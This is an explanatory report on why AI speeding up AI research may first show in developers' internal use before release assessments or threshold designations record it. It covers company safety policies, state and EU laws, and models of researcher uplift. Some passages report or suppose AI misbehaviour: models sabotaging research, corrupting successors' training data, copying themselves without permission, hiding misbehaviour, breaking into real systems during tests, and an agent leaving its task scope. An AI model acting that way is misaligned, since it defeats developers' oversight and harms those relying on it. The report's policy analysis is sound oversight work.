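# Why AI research acceleration may first appear in internal use before any release assessment

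## The argument and the terms it uses

AI research acceleration is the speeding up of AI progress by AI systems themselves. A small number of companies, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable systems, called frontier models. Their staff now use the models for a good part of their own work, especially writing code. If that help brings the next model sooner, the effect starts inside the company, sometimes with a model the public has never heard of. The formal checks whose results developers publish have mostly come later, when a model is about to be released, so AI may already be speeding up AI research before any public document records it.

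### From training run to release

A developer trains a frontier model for weeks or months on a large cluster of chips, then trains it further to turn the raw result into a usable assistant or agent. The developer's staff can then start using the model, and they sometimes use an unfinished version earlier. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the model ever reaches a customer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of internal deployment. In the most limited, an employee asks the model everyday professional questions. In a more extensive form, the employee hands over part of a workstream and builds on the output. In the most extensive, the model acts as a virtual co-worker that makes its own decisions on whole projects. The user can also be another AI system.

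Before offering a model outside the company, a developer normally carries out a release assessment, which means testing the model for dangerous abilities and writing down a judgement of the risk. The assessment usually appears as a document called a system card. The developer may then sell the model generally, offer it to a few chosen customers, or keep it inside the company. A risk report, issued at intervals, covers all of a developer's significant models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a section on these reports.

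That policy is one of several in which developers set thresholds, levels of capability that call for stronger precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version tied each level to a set of safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not have them ready in time. One kind of threshold concerns AI research itself, and Anthropic's current one is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. A designation is a developer's formal decision that it has met a threshold. The policy requires the extra precautions only once the developer makes that designation, even if it is already well past the threshold.

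### Automation, uplift and acceleration

People who discuss AI's help with research often run together three quantities that can differ by a wide margin.

AI R&D automation is the extent to which AI carries out parts of the research process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and preparing the data), running them, and analysing the results.

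Researcher uplift is a multiplier on people's effective output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it precisely with a thought experiment. Suppose a company could have all its employees think, write, code and hold meetings X times faster, but only if they gave up AI assistance entirely. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would be indifferent between that speedup and AI assistance.

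AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI progress runs faster than it would without AI's help.

Take a researcher who used to spend five hours of a ten-hour day writing code. An assistant now writes 90% of the lines, and the researcher needs one hour to instruct it and check what comes back. Automation of coding stands at 90%. The old day's work takes six hours instead of ten, so uplift, if the mix of work stays the same, is 10/6, or about 1.7. Progress gains less than that, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas and the assistant has not supplied any. Redwood Research offers a rule of thumb for this step. The pace of algorithmic progress varies as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45, and better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs accounting for the rest. With compute held fixed:

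- algorithmic progress: 1.67^0.55 ≈ 1.32
- overall progress: (2/3 × 1.32) + 1/3 ≈ 1.2

An assistant that writes nine tenths of the code would therefore make AI progress about a fifth faster, but the exponent behind this estimate is a guess. Redwood also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would make overall progress anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. With the central values, even a fourfold uplift yields only about 2.15 times the algorithmic progress and 1.75 times the overall progress.

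Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that this implied an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, but nobody in the exchange thinks that eight times as much code means eight times as much research.

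### The argument in four steps

1. A model's ability to do AI research has its largest effect where a developer applies it to its own research.
2. That use starts before release and can happen without one.
3. Developers have made designations on the strength of tests of single models, timed to release.
4. So acceleration can build up before a designation records it.

The first step relies on a developer having a very large supply of chips for experiments, the code that trains frontier models, and unpublished methods, all of which outside customers lack. Stix and colleagues add that a model would replace the labour of AI researchers, which is the scarcest and most valuable the company employs. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible, but they note that a great deal of automation might produce little acceleration, because experiments wait for compute and new tools fit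 badly into old ways of working. The premise would be in doubt if a developer used its models heavily for a year or two and its progress did not speed up, or if outside groups, working only with released models, found algorithmic improvements as fast as developers do.

AP (2026) reported in November, citing an analysis by METR, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The analysis, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can see only part of the support for the conclusion.

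The evidence for the second step is firmer. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the most powerful systems spend months in internal use before public release; OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in house for six months. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 but kept its best model, which had gold-medal performance in competition mathematics, internal for months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its staff worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold a model that is good at AI research, because selling it gives rivals the same tool, but withholding it means forgoing revenue. If the pressure to sell prevailed and staff got new models only days before customers did, the premise would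 still be true but would no longer matter. Evidence that early internal versions are too unfinished for serious research would also weaken the premise.

The third premise is a claim about past practice, and it fits the years before November 2026 better than the present. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had to judge whether "the model's capabilities" were well below a threshold or had passed it, so each decision concerned one model. In November 2025 METR (2025) announced a plan for periodic assessments of each company as a whole, and Anthropic's risk reports also look beyond a single launch. A designation based on company-wide evidence would be a counterexample to the premise, and there is now at least something close to one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its acceleration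 threshold met on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

The fourth step is only that a lag is possible. This is easy to defend but leaves open how long any lag has been. METR (2026) identified one way a lag could arise when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models could not automate research and that the risk was therefore very low. METR agreed about the risk but objected that the argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. An assessor who looks only for full automation can miss this acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from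 them was low.

"Plausible" here means that a lag may occur, not that it must. A developer can set its threshold low, or base it on expected rather than observed progress, and the designation may then come before the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads Anthropic's current policy as allowing for expected progress in this way. Repeated designations ahead of measured acceleration would be strong evidence against the fourth step. So would a finding that the extra pace came from more chips or staff, since there would then be no AI-driven acceleration for a designation to lag behind.

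### Where the argument came from

The argument grew out of a wider complaint, made in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, about safety policies that centred on checks before public release. METR reasoned that such checks suit cars, children's toys and medical devices because the main danger from those products falls on the people who use them. But a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on the company's own servers. Thieves may steal it, employees may secretly misuse it, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging further research. The model could do this during training, before anyone has scheduled a test. METR also observed that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a product, but once the model's weights exist, someone can steal them.

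METR wanted developers to keep pre-release tests, but also to forecast future models' abilities and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It asked them to secure a model's weights before building a stronger successor, monitor internal use, and disclose dangerous capabilities and how they would handle them. It also called for much stronger whistleblower protection so that the public could trust these disclosures. It mentioned research automation only in passing, as one of the abilities that would justify these precautions.

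Three months later, a paper from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, put research automation near the centre of its argument. The April 2025 paper, by Stix and colleagues, described a loop in which a developer uses its best model to help build a better one, which then becomes the automated researcher for the next round. They worried a good deal about visibility. Outsiders had been able to watch AI capabilities grow for a decade and extrapolate with some success, they wrote, but automated research conducted in private could break the trend without anyone outside noticing. They conceded that public evidence about internal deployment was thin, and much of their account describes what companies could do rather than what anyone had observed them doing.

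They made five requests:

- that developers extend their safety policies to internal deployment, with tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend) before internal use begins;
- that they write rules on who may use an internal model and for what, with tiers of access;
- that they set up a technical team and a separate board to supervise internal deployment;
- that they share system cards and safety documents with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before internal deployment;
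- that they prepare emergency plans jointly with governments.

Neither METR nor Apollo proposed a way to measure how much faster research was going. Both asked for earlier scrutiny of models, and a developer could meet most of their requests without measuring how much its own research had sped up.

### Why a delay would matter

Acceleration leaves other people less time to prepare than they expected. If a developer's progress doubles in pace, four months between the start of the speed-up and its designation contain eight months of progress at the old rate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models with more extreme cases, in which automated research produces many years of progress in months. Legislatures, standards bodies and retraining schemes do not speed up to match.

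Safety research might speed up too, but Chan and colleagues suspect that it is harder to accelerate than capabilities research because success is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can look as if it has improved. Human reviewers would also face more code, more experiments and weightier decisions each week. But Chan and colleagues also note that AI agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and that automating routine tasks could free staff to do the auditing. Visible acceleration might also prompt governments to act, which is a reason to record it early.

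A gap between internal use and release can be useful. AI Frontiers calls it a possible "adaptation buffer", a period in which, for instance, security firms could use the new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get a similar one. This works only if the developer tells someone outside the company about the model.

Delay matters even more if the gains compound. Better models speed up the researchers, who then produce better models sooner, and Cotra thinks this could run extremely fast from where Anthropic stood in autumn 2026. She also says that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A designation that comes some months late would miss the start of a much larger acceleration if the compounding is stronger, but only a modest head start if the second effect is.

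## What triggers an assessment, and what it leaves out

A designation can't come before the assessment it is based on, so its timing depends partly on what obliges a developer to run one. The usual trigger is a planned launch, but Anthropic has tried several others. From October 2024, its policy called for a full reassessment once effective compute (which combines the amount of training computation with gains in efficiency) had grown fourfold, or once six months of improvements made after the main training run had accumulated. The interval had previously been three months, and Anthropic lengthened it because teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones.

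### The triggers in Anthropic's current policy

Under Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, three things can start an assessment:

- **The calendar.** Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months.
- **A release.** It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.
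- **An internal model.** It publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, well above those of the models it has already analysed.

The provision on internal models could cover a model that speeds up research and never goes on sale. But the 30-day period starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when the model is first used. Whether an unreleased model enters the periodic risk report depends on a similar comparison with earlier models. The policy always requires including an internal model only if Anthropic deploys it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model that makes every researcher somewhat faster, while the researchers still direct the work, does not fit that description, so its inclusion depends on how risky the company thinks it is.

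The reporting schedule also leaves gaps. Each risk report describes the models in use on a coverage date, which can fall up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes every six months and uses the full 30 days each time, a model that enters internal use the day after a coverage date would first appear in a report about seven months later, unless Anthropic judged it risky enough to analyze separately before then. With reports every three months, the wait would be about four months.

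### Which model, and who decides

A release assessment covers the version that customers will get, but staff often use a different one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Developers may also let an internal system do things that no customer's copy can, such as read the company's code, launch training runs or direct other models. And because no customer depends on a stable version, the company can keep adjusting an internal model without reaching a natural point for a test. Results for the release version are therefore a fair guide to what the underlying model knows, but a poor guide to how much work it gets done with access to the company's code and chips.

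At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. Ordinarily, then, the people running the company decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

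Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the AI R&D threshold and the redactions would stop an outside researcher from judging the overall risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, and its reviews show roughly how long outside scrutiny takes. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. It came out on 20 October. The review of the section on automated research, for which METR had extensive non-public data, came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic published the report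 and sixteen weeks after the coverage date of 15 July. METR's review of the February report came out in May. Outside reviewers may well correct a developer's judgement, but so far their corrections have arrived months after the situation they concern.

### What a designation changes

Once Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the AI R&D threshold, the model counts as "highly capable" under the policy. Compulsory outside review then becomes possible, and two promises that depend on competitors may apply. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can already make that argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. The policy contains no automatic pause outside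 these two situations.

The policy also lists work that Anthropic plans to do at this level:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic tests of its models' behavioural tendencies;
- attacks by its own staff on its own safeguards.

Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. They include security that can withstand well-resourced state attackers, protection against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive, and treating safety evidence as suspect because AI systems may have produced much of it. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

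A late designation would therefore delay outside review, the competitor promises and a public warning, but not necessarily every precaution. In February 2026, under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for full automation of entry-level research work. Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

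### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically faster scaling. The February 2026 rewrite defined the acceleration condition as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

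Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the April text, the company could meet the threshold in either of two ways. One was for its models to be able to replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other was "dramatic acceleration", which had two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI.
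2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

Version 3.4, the July text, keeps the condition on replacing staff but tightens the one on acceleration. Progress must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, where "sustained" means over at least three generations of models. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it could.

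A footnote defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubled progress then means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

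For overall progress to double, researchers' output would have to rise by much more than a factor of two. Under Redwood Research's rule of thumb, algorithmic progress must run 2.5 times as fast. With the central labour exponent, that requires researchers' output to rise by a factor of about 5.3. The factor is about 4 with Redwood's higher exponent and about 21 with its lower one. A company could therefore be using AI heavily, with real acceleration, well before its overall progress doubled.

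The July change also affects which kinds of acceleration count. Suppose a developer's best sustained pace before AI helped was 10 points a year on some scale of capability. Discoveries then become harder to make, so the pace would drop to 6 without AI but is 12 with it. AI has doubled the pace of progress, which meets the April condition on the rate. The July wording would require 20 points a year, double the earlier best, so the developer falls well short.

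Anthropic made this change deliberately because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. If AI's help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, the company reasons, the most likely future is continued steady progress. This is a sensible way to detect a runaway process, but AI could be doing half the work of advancing the field without ever crossing the threshold, and waiting for a designation would not reveal it.

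The timing has also drawn suspicion. The new wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. In May, Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" such efforts and now covers models that can stand in for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report concedes that Anthropic's models may give attackers significant help but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers the new AI R&D wording harder to parse but acceptable. He objects to the habit of revising rules when a model is about to test them and thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold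 even when it technically has not, which fits what Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated either by an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

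The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines separate levels for acceleration and automation. The acceleration level applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

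| Threshold | Condition | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models can replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | The models |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Twice the expected and the fastest sustained rates without AI, plausibly due in large part to automation | The company's progress |
| OpenAI, High | Like a strong engineering assistant for every researcher | A model's effect on staff |
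| OpenAI, Critical | An agent better than human research scientists, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | A model, or the company's progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Progress, traced to a model |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Can do the work of any AI research team at comparable cost | A model |

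All three companies have at least one condition about the pace of progress that testing a single model cannot settle. Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on what has already happened, so a model cannot reach it until someone has used the model. OpenAI's time-based sign of the Critical level by definition takes several months to appear, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. Anthropic's condition is the easiest to apply early because the company may act on progress it expects, as it did in November.

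### Mythos Preview and Model 2

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. By early April, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the company's ordinary access controls and monitoring had not been built for, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy.

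Six weeks is a short time to measure a change in research pace. Even if Mythos Preview had doubled the pace on its first day, the company would have gained only six extra weeks of progress by the announcement. The case shows that staff get a head start, but it is weak evidence that an important acceleration went unrecorded during those weeks.

If the company never releases a model, the interval has no natural end. On 14 August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as describing a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Staff were using Model 2 and its released predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026),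 the data included material for training other models. A model used in this way can affect its successors even if no customer uses it.

How much better Model 2 is at research depends on the measure. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a gap thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother to round out its general skills. If so, a general index could understate a model's gains in research. But the newer Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview on the research test, so the test is noisy, or at least does not track general strength closely.

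Anthropic told Axios that it kept Model 2 internal because the model is one of many exploratory versions that the company routinely trains and does not intend to release. It also wrote that Model 2 was a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It disclosed another model, Model 1, which was broadly similar to the Mythos models and which it did not expect to deploy widely even inside the company. An unreleased model is therefore not in itself a sign of a hidden leap. The heavy use of Model 2 matters more. Outsiders learned of that use, which a system card would never have covered, because Anthropic's policy extends to some unreleased models.

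### What the law requires for internal use

Three sets of rules apply to internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. The EU AI Act's obligations on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how signatories can meet them. Maheshwari and colleagues read all three as requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out those plans, and write reports on their safeguards and the remaining risk.

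Kwon and Casper examined the same rules in January 2026 and found three gaps that could still let internal systems escape much of this oversight.

The California and New York laws both explicitly cover internal use, but neither defines key terms that trigger its duties, such as using a model "extensively". New York requires developers to register, which at least tells the state whom to watch, but California does not. In Europe, the AI Act probably covers a company that puts a system into service for its own use, but it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. A model that did only AI research might come close to qualifying for that exemption. The case would be much weaker for a model that also wrote code for the company's products.

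The American laws require quarterly summaries on internal use and a yearly review of the developer's safety framework, but they don't define which changes to a system call for a new disclosure in between. Under the European code, a developer must reassess a high-risk model when its capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. A model that improves a little every week may never have one change large enough to qualify.

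Regulators have limited information about internal models. In California and New York they receive confidential summaries without the underlying test data, and they cannot check the summaries independently. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also protects some employees who report problems, while New York does not, according to Kwon and Casper. In Europe, the detailed report on a model is due when the developer places it on the market, so the main document for a purely internal system is the developer's general safety framework. People outside the company can't easily tell what these documents omit, because an internal model has no outside users to report problems and no outside researchers to test it.

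Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to assumptions carried over from product regulation, much as METR had done for developers' own policies. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing starts. The comparison fits accidents and misuse but is less helpful for acceleration, which is a change in speed and can happen even when every system behaves well.

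The quarterly summaries give some officials information sooner. If a developer uses a model extensively from January, California could know about its risks by spring, even if the public never hears of it. But the duties that Kwon and Casper describe concern risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer could meet them all without disclosing how much faster its research had become, and proposals to make companies report this are still under discussion.

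### Moving the gate earlier

Developers can, however, assess a model before their own staff start using it, and some already do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment. Such a review, together with risk reports that cover unreleased models, meets much of what METR asked for in January 2025.

The review appears in the chapter on misalignment, which covers the risk that a model might sabotage research, corrupt its successors' training data or run copies of itself without permission. Such a review can stop a dangerous model from getting access to the company's systems. But a model that is honest, obedient and extremely good at AI research ought to pass, and such a model is likely to speed up research the most.

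Anthropic's other controls on internal use have similar aims. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, the company paused some evaluations, and it paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. It also extended its monitoring to most internal use of its strongest agents. Anthropic presents these steps as putting safety ahead of speed within the company, and the pauses may well have slowed some research. The monitoring records could help someone work out how much research the agents do, but neither the pauses nor the monitoring was meant to detect acceleration.

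Google DeepMind ties its internal reviews more directly to research capability. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its more advanced levels for machine-learning research. These reviews don't depend on a release date, but the company must first recognise that a model has reached the relevant level. If that is the level for research acceleration, the speed-up has already happened by then.

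OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is the clearest case of a developer restricting a model well before release. The company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*). It paused some of the development work and tightened restrictions on testing the model (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). OpenAI was especially careful after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

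By 1 September, OpenAI was preparing a broad release of Astra in which only a small group of testers would get the model's full power (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Later that month, the company decided not to release the next Astra model at all, this time because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

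These events show that developers do not act only at release. They tell us little about research acceleration, however, because OpenAI acted on hacking ability in August and on disobedience in September. Staff may also still be allowed to use a model that the company decides not to sell. If the company pauses one model, it can use the chips set aside for that model to train or run others, so research as a whole may slow down very little. To restrain acceleration, a company would have to limit its total use of AI for research, or the compute behind it, whereas the restrictions on Astra applied to a single model.

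At any gate, however early, testers can only forecast how much a model will accelerate research, because that depends on what researchers and agents do with it over the following months and on how much compute they have for experiments. On the day training ends, by contrast, they can test whether the model can break into a mock network. Acceleration can also build up over several models, each a modest improvement on the last. Anthropic's rule on internal models might miss such a series until the next periodic report, since it applies only when a model's risks significantly exceed those of models already analysed.

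The premise that designations rest on tests of single models, timed to release, therefore only partly holds. The timing no longer describes Anthropic well, and OpenAI has shown that it will restrict a model before release when the danger is hacking. But the focus on single models is still a problem for research acceleration, because a review before internal use covers one model at a time, as a system card does. Anthropic's periodic risk report is broad enough to cover the company's progress as a whole. In August, the company used it to conclude that it had not yet met the acceleration threshold, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

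## How models that cannot do research alone still speed it up

Even a good test of research ability can be a poor guide to how much a model speeds up a company's research, because in most such tests the model works alone. A developer's staff work alongside the model. They choose the question, give the model the coding, look at the results and decide what to try next. A model that would fail to complete the whole project alone can still shorten it by days.

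### How help with small tasks shortens a project

Research on AI models runs in a loop. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, gets the code to work, runs the experiment on a cluster of chips, reads the results and then has a better idea. The post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists jobs that would shorten this loop if models took them over:

- turning a researcher's instructions into code, and working out what the researcher meant when the instructions are vague;
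- launching experiments and fixing the minor faults that stop them from running;
- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic;
- spotting anomalies in the data;
- watching experiments in progress and raising an alarm when something goes wrong.

These jobs save time in different ways, and none of them requires the model to have a good research idea. Faster coding lets an experiment start sooner. Catching a bug before launch prevents a wasted run and saves the days a researcher might have spent building on a false result. If an agent restarts a run that crashes overnight, the chips don't sit idle until someone arrives at the office.

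The post also explains that this sort of help should come first because models are easier to train for it. A developer can generate many practice examples of coding or debugging, each with a clear measure of success, or record what its own researchers type and train a model to imitate them. Training a model to have good research ideas is much harder, because whether an idea was good becomes clear only much later, and from few cases. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research.

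### If coding becomes eight times faster

Take again the researcher who spends five hours of a ten-hour day writing code. Suppose a model makes the coding eight times faster and helps with nothing else. The five hours of coding shrink to about 38 minutes, and the old day's work now takes a little over five and a half hours:

uplift = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.78

Even if coding took no time at all, the other five hours would remain, so uplift could never exceed 2.

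This calculation assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher who finishes early starts on the next project, which needs the same mix, so most of the saved time goes into reading, planning and interpreting results. In the new ten-hour day, coding takes about 1.1 hours and everything else takes 8.9. Although coding is eight times faster, the researcher gets through only 1.78 times as much of each kind of work.

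Checking the model's work reduces the gain. If the researcher has to spend an extra hour checking each piece of work that used to take a day, uplift falls from 1.78 to about 1.5.

### If a company writes eight times as much code

Real research is more flexible than this. When code is cheap, a researcher can try three versions of an idea instead of spending an afternoon working out which is best. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amount of each input. In the July 2026 METR note that estimated an uplift of about 2.5 at Anthropic, Kwa started from the most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

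research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. If code output rises by a factor M while the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by M^β. With Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per contributor, that gives

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

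The eight in this formula is the increase in code output, whereas the fixed-proportions calculation used an eightfold increase in coding speed. The two are equal only if people spend the same share of their time coding as before. In the Cobb-Douglas case they do, because researchers find enough uses for the extra code to keep coding for half the day. With fixed proportions, they would spend much less time coding, and code output could never more than double, however fast coding became. Output could rise eightfold in that model only if people wrote code that their research didn't need.

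Kwa then used a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which adds a number σ for how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Fixed proportions correspond to σ = 0 and Cobb-Douglas to σ = 1. At higher values, code and other work become closer to interchangeable. If g is the speed-up per hour of coding and U is the researcher uplift, then

- U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))
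- M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Both formulas assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done. With β at one half, they give these results:

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster | Code output in that case | Uplift if code output is 8 times higher | Coding speed-up needed for that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 times | impossible | none is enough |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4.2 times | 2.75 | 23 times |
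| 1 | 2.83 | 8 times | 2.83 | 8 times |
| 2 | 4.50 | 14 times | 2.91 | 4.8 times |

An eightfold increase in coding speed is consistent with an uplift anywhere from 1.78 to 4.5, while an eightfold increase in code output narrows the range to between 2.75 and 2.91. Output narrows the range because the amount of code people choose to write is evidence of how useful more code is to them. If coding had become extremely fast and the extra code were also very valuable, researchers would have written far more than eight times as much.

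Very low values of σ also look unlikely. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times faster and take up only 3.5% of people's time, which Kwa finds implausible.

The narrow range is partly luck. Near σ = 1, a small change in σ shifts the logarithm of uplift by roughly

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (change in σ)

The bracket equals zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and is only 0.08 at M = 8. At M = 20 it would be about 1.5, and uncertainty about σ would again matter a good deal. The result also depends heavily on β. Eight times as much code means an uplift of 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

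### What the extra code is worth

All of these figures treat a line of code written with AI as equal to an older one. Kwa says this may be wrong and gives several ways it could be.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than the difficult code an experiment depends on. Kwa modelled this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming a much smaller speed-up for the high-stakes work. The resulting uplift was between 2.33 and 2.66.

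AI-written code may also be wordier. In an early METR trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is wordier by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and uplift in the split model falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because code output kept rising steeply after AI was writing most of the code.

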